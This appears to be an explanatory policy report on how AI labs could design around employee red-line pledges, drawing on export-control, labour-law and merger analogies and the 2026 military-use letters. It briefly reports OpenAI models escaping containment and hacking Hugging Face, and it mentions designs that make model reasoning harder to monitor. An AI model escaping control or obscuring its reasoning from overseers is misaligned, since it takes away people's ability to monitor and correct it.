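# How AI labs could design around a known employee red-line trigger

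## What is a red-line trigger, and what counts as designing around it?

In disputes between artificial intelligence (AI) companies and their staff, a red line is an act or condition that employees say their employer must not cross. Employees can make a conditional pledge to stop work or resign if the company crosses it. The people who make the pledge are its signatories, and the event that obliges them to act is its trigger. The companies in question are the "labs" that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

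A pledge can only deter managers who know about it, so signatories have good reason to publish their red line. But managers who know the exact wording can plan around it, and the lab may end up doing what its staff feared without ever meeting the condition that triggers the pledge. Such conduct is a design-around, even if the lab acts in good faith. Labs divide up projects, release products in stages and work through partners for ordinary commercial reasons, and any of these practices may have that effect if staff wrote the condition with other arrangements in mind.

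Interest in collective action of this kind grew during 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. The Irish Times reported that a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wanted to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments".

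### Participation triggers and conduct triggers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the online forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposes that researchers pledge to "walk away" from work on advancing AI models for at least K months once at least N employees of every frontier lab have signed the same pledge. It leaves both numbers open and suggests seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Walking away could mean a holiday, a sabbatical, unpaid leave, a walkout against company policy, or coming to work but refusing everything except safety projects. A website would verify that signatories worked at the labs and keep their names confidential until enough people had signed. It would also publish a running count for each lab, identified only by an anonymous label, so that signatories could see when the threshold was close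 and plan for it.

That condition depends on how many employees sign, not on what a lab trains or releases, so managers could not prevent a stoppage by changing their models. They would have to influence employees by persuading them, paying them more or letting them go. Because the condition requires N signatures from each of the seven labs, a shortfall at one would prevent a stoppage at all of them. The author asked readers whether the condition should be different.

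In November 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten described one form a trigger can take, in a post about how safety-minded staff might organise. Suppose OpenAI's managers order researchers to build a looped transformer, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build one first. A looped transformer is a variant of the neural-network design behind current language models, and it makes a model's reasoning harder for humans to monitor. The researchers could ask organised colleagues at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If the answer is yes, neither company needs to fear that the other will race ahead. This is a conduct trigger, because the trigger is something a lab does.

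The example is a thought experiment about unions that do not exist yet. The post concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the design, and that a deal of this kind may be borderline legal. It does not address the problem of drafting the trigger. Somebody would have to decide which designs count as looped, and Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported an ongoing dispute over whether OpenAI's Astra model is already a step towards opaque reasoning.

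As of November 2026, no group of employees at an AI lab appears to have a public conduct-trigger pledge in force, though a confidential one could exist. Staff and researchers have taken other kinds of public action. A letter that Fortune (2026) covered in July asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, without specifying what anyone will do if the government declines. Google DeepMind's UK staff launched a bid for a union in May over military contracts (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

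A real conduct trigger dates from November 2018, when Google engineer Liz Fong-Jones called for a strike fund over Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was secretly developing for China. According to *Google employees pledge $200K to engineers to go on strike* (2018), 21 current and two former employees put up $125,000, and Fong-Jones said she would add $100,000. Accounts of the trigger differ. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Some Google staff members collect money for strike fund* (2018) describes it as a launch in China without a proper review of the privacy implications. Boing Boing (2018) describes it as shipping without sign-off from Google's security and privacy staff, and The Register (2018) as managers pressuring those staff to sign off. These are reporters' summaries of what Fong-Jones wrote on Twitter, but they would work differently as triggers.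 If managers pressured the reviewers until they signed off, Google would meet The Register's trigger but not Boing Boing's.

Google called Dragonfly "exploratory" and said it had made no decision about a launch. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said the month before that the project was "very early", while people working on it described pressure to have it ready for early 2019. Both accounts could be true, because a company can get a product ready for release without having decided to release it. If employees have set their red line at launch, nothing triggers it until the work is finished.

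### A sample pledge

The following pledge is invented. No group of employees has adopted it, and it serves throughout as the test case for each workaround.

> We will stop capabilities work for 60 days if the lab deploys a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP before an outside evaluator has reported that its safeguards meet the lab's published standard. We will do this only if 150 of the 200 of us judge that this has happened.

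A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a computer, and the total number of FLOPs is a rough measure of a training run's size. 10^27 is a one followed by 27 zeros. Safeguards are measures, such as monitoring and limits on access, that keep a model from being misused or acting outside its developers' control. Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes models more capable. The 200 are the signatories.

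The promise to stop for 60 days is the consequence. The rest of the sentence is the trigger, which consists of an actor, an act, an object, a time and a proof.

| Part | Words in the pledge | Conduct that may stay outside them | Ordinary reason for the same conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "the lab" | A partner, or an affiliate (a company under common control with the lab), offers the model | Firms often sell software through partners |
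| Act | "deploys" | The lab calls the release a test, or uses the model only inside the company | Trials with few users find faults early |
| Object | "a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP" | The lab splits the training run, counts only part of it, or trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs | Smaller models cost less to run |
| Time | "before an outside evaluator has reported" | The lab picks the order of release, report and any change to its standard | Evaluations run late and standards need revision |
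| Proof | "150 of the 200 of us judge" | Signatories learn too little, or too late, to be sure | Trade secrets and security limit who sees what |

A lab sets off the trigger only if its conduct meets all five parts. The signatories therefore have to establish every part, and a lab can avoid a stoppage by exploiting weak wording in just one.

The lab can influence even the evaluator, which looks like the firmest element because it comes from outside. The lab grants access, negotiates the terms of publication and writes the standard against which the evaluator measures the safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, is to place a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain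 how redactions affect its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Under an arrangement from the same November, staff of the evaluation nonprofit METR are to have "employee-like access" at Anthropic, but Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* noted that the company excludes model architectures from what its employees should share with them.

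An evaluator working under terms like these could do serious work and still leave the sample pledge in dispute. Suppose the evaluator reports that the safeguards meet the standard "on the evidence available" and lists three questions it could not examine. Even if nobody had acted improperly, the 200 signatories could split. Some would say that the condition for release was satisfied, while others would say that no evaluator had yet reported what the pledge requires.

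### The test is the effect

Conduct counts as a design-around, whatever its motive, if it stays outside the wording of a red line but produces the outcome the signatories drew the line to prevent. Applying this definition requires knowing the line's purpose, which the sample pledge does not state. We therefore assume the signatories want nobody to put a very capable model to work until someone outside the lab has checked its safeguards.

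Suppose a lab has finished training a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP and has no evaluator's report. If it sells access to the public and admits the size of the run, it commits an open breach. The trigger applies, and the only remaining question is whether the signatories keep their word. If it sells access but tells staff that training took 8 × 10^26 FLOP, it still meets every factual condition of the pledge, but the signatories do not know it. In this second case, which is concealment, the signatories need the true figure, and better drafting would not help much because the pledge already covers the conduct.

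Now suppose the lab doesn't sell the model but gives it to 3,000 of its own engineers, who let it write and run code all day. Everyone knows the size of the training run. If "deploys" means release to customers, the lab has kept to the wording of the trigger while using an unchecked model on a large scale. This is a full design-around. Finally, suppose the lab shelves the model because it costs too much to run. The trigger isn't met here either, but this is an innocent change of plan because the danger is also absent.

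It can be hard to tell a change of plan from a design-around while it is happening. A lab might cut a planned run from 2 × 10^27 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP. If the resulting model is much weaker, the lab may have done what the signatories hoped for, and if the pledge prompted the cut, the pledge has worked. But if better training methods make the smaller model just as capable, the lab gets the result the signatories feared while staying below the line. The paperwork would look the same in both cases, and only the model's capabilities would differ.

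A definition by effect is useful because signatories can seldom observe motive, but they can sometimes observe who is using a model and for what. In the disagreement over OpenAI's assessors, for example, outsiders cannot settle why the company chose its terms, but they can compare the access it gave with the access its chief executive had promised. A manager might fairly object that the definition is too broad, since it attaches an unflattering label to people who never thought about the pledge, but the label does not accuse them of bad faith.

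A second, stronger objection is that signatories may agree on the pledge's wording but not its purpose. Someone who signed to protect the public from an unchecked product would see nothing wrong with the 3,000 engineers, but someone who feared that a lab would use an unchecked model to build the next one would see what the pledge was supposed to stop. Until the group writes down its purpose, the two will reach different answers when they apply the definition.

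### How much doubt is enough

Under the sample pledge, a stoppage needs 150 people to judge that the lab crossed the line. A signatory who is unsure and says nothing has the same effect on the count as one who says no, so the lab can avoid a stoppage without convincing its staff that it kept to the line.

A small drop in each signatory's probability of concluding that the lab has crossed the line can make it unlikely that the required 150 out of 200 will agree. If the signatories judge independently and each has probability p of reaching that conclusion, the number who do so follows a binomial distribution with an average of 200p and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(200 × p × (1 − p)). When p is 0.8, the average is 160, the standard deviation is about 5.7, and the normal approximation gives a 97% chance of reaching 150. When p is 0.7, the average is 140, the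 standard deviation is about 6.5, and the chance is 7%.

So a ten-percentage-point shift, or 20 of 200 employees changing their minds, turns a near-certain stoppage into an unlikely one. In the second case, an average of 140 employees still believe their lab crossed a line they had publicly drawn, but they keep working.

Small doubts about several parts of the trigger can together keep it from being met. Suppose a signatory votes yes only when satisfied on the actor, the act, the object and the time, and is satisfied on each, independently, with probability 0.95. The probability of a yes vote is then 0.95^4, or about 0.81, and 150 votes are almost assured. If each probability falls to 0.92, the probability of a yes vote falls to about 0.72, and the chance of reaching 150 votes is about 16%. A slightly unusual contract, a release that the lab calls a preview and a compute figure with a margin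 of error could together cause that drop without making any single part of the trigger seriously doubtful.

Signatories also have reasons to welcome doubt. According to the LessWrong proposal, those who walk out could lose their jobs, savings and reputations. Foreign staff on visas such as the H-1B could also lose the right to remain in the United States unless they find a new sponsor within 60 days of losing their post. US labour law protects workers who strike over workplace conditions, but Astral Codex Ten notes that those who strike over a safety issue unrelated to the workplace lose their protection against dismissal. A strike under the sample pledge might well be unprotected. The post argues that companies would hesitate to fire dozens of top researchers at once because they are so hard to replace. That is plausible, but the writer favours organising, and the argument reassures a signatory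 only if dozens do act together.

The count exists to protect each signatory from walking out alone, but requiring 150 means that a modest amount of doubt can keep everyone from walking out. A bar of 100 would almost certainly still be met if p fell to 0.7, but it could commit people to a stoppage that nearly half of them thought unjustified.

Gathering evidence to remove the doubt is also risky. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute this, and the company denies firing them for raising safety concerns. As Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* pointed out, the remaining staff cannot easily tell which account is right. A signatory would have to weigh that uncertainty before asking another team for a compute figure or checking a point with an outside evaluator.

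The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that employees judge independently, because colleagues talk to each other. The Irish Times reported that after Coxon's resignation, AI workers discussed his posts in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners, and one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Those conversations were about AI risk in general, and nobody has observed a vote on a technical trigger. But employees would probably discuss such a vote in the same chats, so their judgements would be correlated.

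The odds change a good deal if signatories' votes are correlated. They might all read the same document, such as a memo from the lab's lawyers explaining why a release is not a deployment. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the memo backfires and raises each signatory's probability of voting yes to 0.9, and a 50% chance that it persuades them and lowers the probability to 0.7. The average is still 0.8, but reaching 150 yes votes is practically certain in the first case and has a 7% chance in the second, so the overall chance is about 54%. With an average of 0.7, split evenly between 0.8 and 0.6, the overall chance is about 48%. If everyone adopts the same verdict, the chance of a stoppage is the chance that the verdict is yes.

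| Average probability of a yes | Independent judgements | One shared influence, up or down by 0.1 | One verdict for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 97% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 48% | 70% |

Correlation makes a confident group less dependable and gives a doubtful group a real chance. It also changes how a lab, or anyone else, could sway the result. Moving the average from 0.8 to 0.7 would mean swaying about 20 people separately if they judged independently, but if their judgments are correlated, one well-argued explanation may be enough. One engineer with a clear record of what the lab trained and who is using it may also be enough, and whichever account circulates first has an advantage.

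Staff turnover can lower the count without changing anybody's opinion. The pledge requires 150 people, and the LessWrong proposal sensibly suggests that signatories revoke their pledge when they leave their lab. If 20 of the 200 signatories leave in an ordinary year and nobody replaces them, the 150 must come from the remaining 180. With independent judgements and p still at 0.8, the chance of reaching 150 falls from 97% to about 15%.

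## How do firms behave when a regulatory threshold is published?

No lab is known to be working under a conduct-trigger pledge, so the best evidence of how a lab might respond to one comes from companies facing government thresholds. Company responses to three of these thresholds are well documented: US limits on AI chip exports, French labour laws that apply from 50 employees, and the deal size above which US companies must report a merger.

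A firm can respond to a threshold in two ways. In a real response, it changes what it does, for instance by building a slower chip or hiring fewer people. In a reporting response, it changes only what it counts or declares, much as a bank customer might split a cash deposit to stay under a reporting limit. Under the sample pledge, a lab makes a real response if it trains with 9 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^27, and a reporting response if it still uses 2 × 10^27 but leaves enough of the training out of its total to stay under the threshold.

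### Chips built to fit the rule

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, citing their use in weapons design and surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also had a processing score of 4,800 or more. The score was the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is just enough to meet the second condition.

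Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used to train AI models, met both conditions, with a data rate of exactly 600. A month after the rule came out, *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reported that Chinese server makers were advertising a substitute, the A800, with a data rate of 400. Nvidia told Lee that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips "programmable" to reach 600.

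Nvidia moved quickly. It disclosed in late August that Washington was restricting the A100, and the A800 went into production in the third quarter. Nvidia had an ordinary commercial reason to hurry, since it expected the limits to affect about $400 million of sales to China in a single quarter.

The company later did the same with its newer H100, producing the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), by DeepSeek engineers who used the H800, gives the data rate of its links as 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that both substitutes contained chips basically identical to the originals. Apart from the slower links, the only difference was that the H800 performed worse on 64-bit calculations, which matter more for scientific computing than for AI.

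| Chip | Data rate (GB per second) | Processing score | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | Above 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | Above 4,800 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | Above 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | Above 4,800 | No | Yes |

Nvidia did respond to the threshold, by selling a different product that was worse in one respect. An analyst whom Lee quoted thought the A800 looked like a repackaged A100, but he also called it a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together.

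DeepSeek had to work around that downgrade when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to Zhao and colleagues, the engineers put eight fast network cards in each server and avoided one common way of dividing calculations between chips, because it needs a fast link. They also assigned up to 20 of each chip's processing units to moving data. V3 sends each fragment of text to eight of its 256 sub-networks, known as experts. The engineers changed the model's design so that, when the experts were spread over eight servers, no fragment went to more than four of the servers.

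Zhao and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance for V3. Developers tend to speak well of their own models, but the bureau had already written in October 2023 that some chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The A800 and H800 were design-arounds by the definition in the previous section, because Nvidia complied with the rule and Chinese developers could still train advanced models.

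The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the data-rate condition, so a processing score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. To try to prevent buyers from switching to a larger number of smaller chips, the bureau also introduced a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area. It restricted data-centre chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier put lighter restrictions on somewhat weaker chips.

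For example, a hypothetical chip that scores 1,600 on 250 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6.4 and needs a licence. A larger chip with the same score on 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.0, so it doesn't need one. A buyer could combine three of the larger chips to reach a total score of 4,800, but that would take more than three times as much silicon as using three of the smaller ones.

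Nvidia's business in China then shrank. China had provided as much as a quarter of the company's data-centre revenue, but Fortune (2024) reported that that share had fallen to a "mid-single-digit percentage". The share fell partly because sales grew elsewhere, with Nvidia's total data-centre revenue rising 217% in the same financial year. But NVIDIA's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* reports that sales to China also "declined significantly" because of the licensing requirements.

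Nvidia again designed chips to fit the rule. By early 2024 it was shipping alternatives that needed no licence, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*, but this time complying meant a much larger cut in performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the processing score of Nvidia's B300, the best chip available in the United States, with that of the best chip the company could export under each set of limits. The B300 scored 3.54 times as high as the best chip allowed under the 2022 rule and 23.6 times as high as the best allowed under a January 2025 rule, which kept the 4,800 and 5.92 limits. These scores are theoretical peaks that don't account for memory, and the comparison assumes that nobody evades the controls.

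In December 2025 the US government approved exports of the more powerful H200 to selected customers in return for 25% of the sales. This brought the gap back down to 3.54, reversing most of the earlier widening without any new workaround by Nvidia.

### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In the years discussed here, these laws included the duty to set up a works council. An unusually large number of firms have just under 50 employees. Economists call such a cluster bunching, and they measure it against an estimate of how many firms of each size there would be without the threshold.

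To do this, a researcher counts the firms at each size, leaves out the sizes near 50 and fits a smooth curve through the rest. The researcher then uses the curve to predict the number of firms at the omitted sizes. The figures below are invented.

| Employees | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms predicted by the curve | 420 | 400 | 380 | 360 | 345 | 330 |
| Firms observed | 450 | 480 | 670 | 160 | 205 | 270 |
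| Difference | +30 | +80 | +290 | −200 | −140 | −60 |

There are 400 more firms below the threshold than the curve predicts, and 400 fewer above it. The excess is roughly the number of firms the curve predicts for one size class. We would expect this pattern if 400 firms that would otherwise have had 50 to 52 employees stayed smaller. If the excess and the shortfall differed, the researcher would have to look for another explanation, such as firms closing or a poorly fitted curve.

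The method cannot identify which of the 670 firms responded to the law, because size alone does not show why a firm has 49 employees. The curve predicts 380 such firms even without a threshold, and those firms may have no work for a fiftieth person.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what the labour laws cost. They added the laws to an economic model in which more able managers run larger firms, then estimated the model's parameters from the data. They found that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3% variable tax on labour would. So a fairly modest cost can influence how large a firm becomes.

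Bunching in declared headcounts could also come from misreporting. A firm that declares 49 employees might have turned down a fiftieth worker, or hired one and left somebody off the form. Researchers can try to separate the two by comparing declared headcounts with payroll records that list each worker. If the payroll records in the invented example showed only 90 extra firms at 49 employees instead of 290, the other 200 would have more workers than they declared.

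How we read the 2.3% figure depends on how much of the French cluster comes from under-counting. If many firms kept hiring and merely declared 49 employees, the laws held back employment less than the cluster suggests, and more workers went without the protections they were meant to have.

A lab counts its own compute, just as a firm counts the employees it declares. To check the lab's total, signatories would need an equivalent of payroll records, such as logs from the machines that ran the training. They could not use the bunching method, which relies on thousands of firms, because only a handful of labs carry out the largest training runs. If one lab's run ended at 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP, signatories could not infer from that figure why the lab stopped there.

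### Mergers that companies no longer had to report

Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* recounts that before 1976, US companies often bought rivals quietly, hoping the two businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time the authorities found out. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice before completing a large enough deal.

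According to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, congressional amendments that took effect in 2001 raised the deal-size threshold from $15 million to $50 million and removed a separate trigger based on the percentage of shares acquired. The law against anticompetitive mergers still applied to smaller deals, but companies no longer had to tell the authorities about them in advance.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses a difference-in-differences method, comparing changes among newly exempt deals with changes over the same period among deals the reform didn't affect. If both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, the difference between those changes measures the reform's effect. Wollmann found that among newly exempt deals, investigations fell to almost zero while mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding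 to weaker scrutiny.

Companies did respond, carrying out mergers they would not otherwise have attempted. But unlike Nvidia, they did not have to redesign anything to fit the rule. Some owners may have sold to a competitor for ordinary reasons, such as retirement, without thinking about the threshold.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected to Wollmann's study on the grounds that more mergers between competitors do not necessarily harm customers. Later research did find harm in one industry, dialysis clinics. Microeconomic Insights reports that exempt mergers there almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and reduced the quality of care. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have brought benefits of roughly $2 billion at a cost of $10 million. Dialysis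 patients have to live near their clinic, so even a small merger can leave them with little choice. The harm may be smaller in industries where customers can shop more widely.

Share prices offer broader but less direct evidence. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* finds higher abnormal returns (share-price gains beyond what market movements would predict) for both companies that make unreported acquisitions and their competitors. If such mergers only made the buyer more efficient, its competitors should lose business. The competitors' gains fit better with mergers that let the whole industry charge more.

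Companies exempt from review mostly avoided pressure to change their plans, rather than a ban. As Wollmann (2018) notes in the *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"*, the US authorities rarely block mergers outright, because most companies that face a challenge restructure the deal.

The sample pledge could have a similar effect below 10^27 FLOP. It requires no evaluator's report on smaller models, so a lab could release one without any outsider having checked it for fixable faults. The exemption may also widen. The US authorities raise the merger threshold every year, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) notes that the vast majority of deals now go unreviewed. Better training methods could likewise widen the pledge's exemption, even though its threshold stays fixed.

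### What the cases predict for a lab facing its own staff

The chip case suggests that a lab trying to avoid a stoppage would look for the condition of the trigger that is easiest to avoid meeting. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could keep the computing power and lower the data rate. A lab would have more choice under the sample pledge, which has five parts. If it valued the model's size most, it would leave the training run alone and try to change the actor, the act or the timing.

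The same case suggests that avoidance is sometimes welcome. After the bureau changed its measure, Nvidia still sold chips designed to fit the rule, but they were much less powerful. If a pledge's measure closely tracks what the signatories fear, a lab that stays under the threshold will have to give up much of what worried them.

Signatories would find it harder than the bureau did to correct a bad measure. The bureau could require licences, and it rewrote its rule after consulting technical advisers and considering 43 public comments. The new rule still took effect 13 months after the old one was released, and the A800 and H800 were on sale in the meantime. In some other areas of law, authorities also have anti-avoidance rules that let them disregard the form of an arrangement. Signatories can change their pledge only by asking 200 people to agree to a new text, which any of them can refuse,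 and the lab may release the model before that process ends.

Signatories also can't take a lab by surprise, because managers who have read the pledge can plan when to act as well as how. Some banks do this by shrinking their balance sheets just before a reporting date. When companies complained about the short notice they got of new export controls in 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts.

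Employees are less bound by the wording of a threshold than regulators are. Nvidia could rely on the wording of the 2022 rule, because a chip with a data rate below 600 was lawful whatever the bureau had hoped to achieve. But if 150 signatories decide that a release violates their pledge, they can stop work without proving a breach in court, even if the lab's lawyers disagree. A lab that relies on a narrow reading of the pledge therefore takes a risk that Nvidia did not.

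That freedom may matter less than it seems. The signatories have promised to act if they judge that "this has happened", and some will feel bound by the literal words. A lab could tell them, as Nvidia told Lee, that it had met a clear test. On the earlier figures, convincing about 20 of the 200 could prevent a stoppage.

We can't estimate from any of the three cases how likely a lab is to respond, or how strongly. The French laws imposed a small, steady cost on thousands of firms, whereas a pledge threatens a single company with a large loss that may never come. Managers who think their staff are bluffing may not bother to avoid the line.

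We can also learn little from these cases about what happens when the people who set the threshold have to help the company get around it. Nvidia's engineers had not written the export rule, and a French manager can leave a worker off a form without asking the rest of the staff. A lab would need engineers and researchers to shrink or relabel a training run, and some of them could be signatories. They might refuse, or warn other signatories before the model was ready. Managers could give the work to people who had not signed, but with 200 signatories they might struggle to find enough non-signatories with the right skills.

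## What happened when AI employees publicized lines on military use in 2026?

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI publicly asked their companies to deny the US military two uses of AI. Both companies later signed contracts with the Pentagon, and staff, lawyers and rivals disagreed about whether those contracts respected the employees' lines. This is the closest case so far to a real test of a published red line, although the employees made an appeal and did not promise to stop work if their leaders rejected it.

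The dispute started at a third company, Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified military networks. Anthropic's 2025 contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons with no human in the decision to strike, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi). The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted a new contract that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the department had threatened to drop the company, label it a "supply chain risk" and force it by law to remove its safeguards.

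The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. the next day. It also said it did not intend to use AI in either way (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*). Defence officials objected mainly to a private company dictating how the government could use AI.

### What the employees asked for

The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" came out before the deadline passed. The signers urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing permission to use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight" (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*).

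Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported that the letter had more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI at 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on 26 February. Engadget soon counted more than 450, almost 400 of them at Google. Fortune (2026) reported a total of nearly 900 by 10 March. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* later put the totals at nearly 1,000 from Google and over 100 from OpenAI.

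The final totals come to about 0.5% of the workforce at Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had nearly 200,000 employees, and a little over 1% at OpenAI, which had fewer than 10,000. The share was presumably higher among people who build the models, since many Alphabet employees have nothing to do with AI.

The signers argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and that this would work only as long as none of them knew where the others stood. The imagined deal over looped transformers in the first section rests on the same idea. But managers at one company could not learn from an employee letter what managers at the other would do. According to thezvi, OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms.

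One practical advantage of the letter's line as a possible trigger is that it concerns permission. Employees can't see what soldiers or analysts do on a classified network, but they may find out what a contract permits. However, the line's terms are loose. "Domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in US law, and the sentence doesn't specify how much human oversight is enough.

### From a shared line to "all lawful purposes"

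On the evening of 26 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the company had the same red lines as Anthropic. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) also reports that he hoped to sign a contract that would cover any use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons.

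The memo therefore contained two different lines. The first was based on specific activities, and the second on whether a use was illegal and whether it could run from a data centre. They cover the same uses only if all domestic mass surveillance is illegal and every autonomous weapon needs a model on board.

OpenAI reached its agreement the next day, hours after President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts and OpenAI held an all-staff meeting, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It also quotes the contract, which allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes".

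The contract says that the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, that sentence prohibits nothing. In an internal memo that leaked the following week, Amodei told his staff that the defence secretary could change the relevant policy unilaterally, so it was not "a real constraint". OpenAI responded to such concerns by saying that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. Almost all the legal opinions that thezvi had seen rejected this claim, though he thought it was arguable for weapons because the contract cites the Pentagon's weapons directive by date.

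The sample pledge has a similar weakness, since the lab can rewrite the "published standard" that its safeguards must meet.

### Data that the government can buy

US agencies can legally buy personal data that companies collect and sell. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that an agency buying massive amounts of this data and analysing it with AI could in effect be conducting mass surveillance.

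Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for 10 million phones, with no names attached. Each record shows only that a phone was near some address at some time. A model works out where each phone is overnight, matches that address to a resident, and identifies which phones were at a protest or a place of worship. It then adds browsing records from another seller. The agency now has profiles of millions of people without needing a warrant.

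Somebody who signed the letter would probably call this domestic mass surveillance, but a contract that bans only unlawful surveillance permits it if the purchases and the analysis are both lawful. In the past, people had some protection because the analysis took so much labor. At an hour per profile, 10 million profiles would take 5,000 analysts a year, with each working 2,000 hours. In his refusal, Amodei said that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

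OpenAI, by contrast, said the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to carry it out. Both statements can be sincere if the department does not consider analyzing purchased data to be surveillance.

Amodei's leaked memo suggests that this difference decided the negotiations. He told staff that, near the end, the department offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". In the passage, which Lovely reproduces, Amodei says this was the one line that exactly matched the scenario Anthropic feared most. Anthropic refused. If his account is right, the department would accept a general ban on mass domestic surveillance but not one that specifically mentioned analyzing bulk data.

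Amodei's memo is one side's angry account, written within hours of Trump's order. He later apologised and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", The American Bazaar reported. thezvi similarly says the department was willing to compromise on other points but insisted on analysing large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. He relies partly on private sources and sympathises with Anthropic, so his version is not fully independent support.

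On 2 March, OpenAI announced amended wording under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". According to the new text, the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

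On a plain reading, the amendment covers the 10 million phones. As an exercise, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer trying to get around it, in comments that thezvi reproduces. The amendment cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, where "surveillance" has the technical meaning of using a device to acquire the contents of communications. Analysing data that somebody else collected would fall outside that definition. "Tracking" and "monitoring" were harder to get around, but he argued that both imply watching over time. A single search for everyone in Tulsa who had a Samsung phone near a certain street on 2 March would then be neither.

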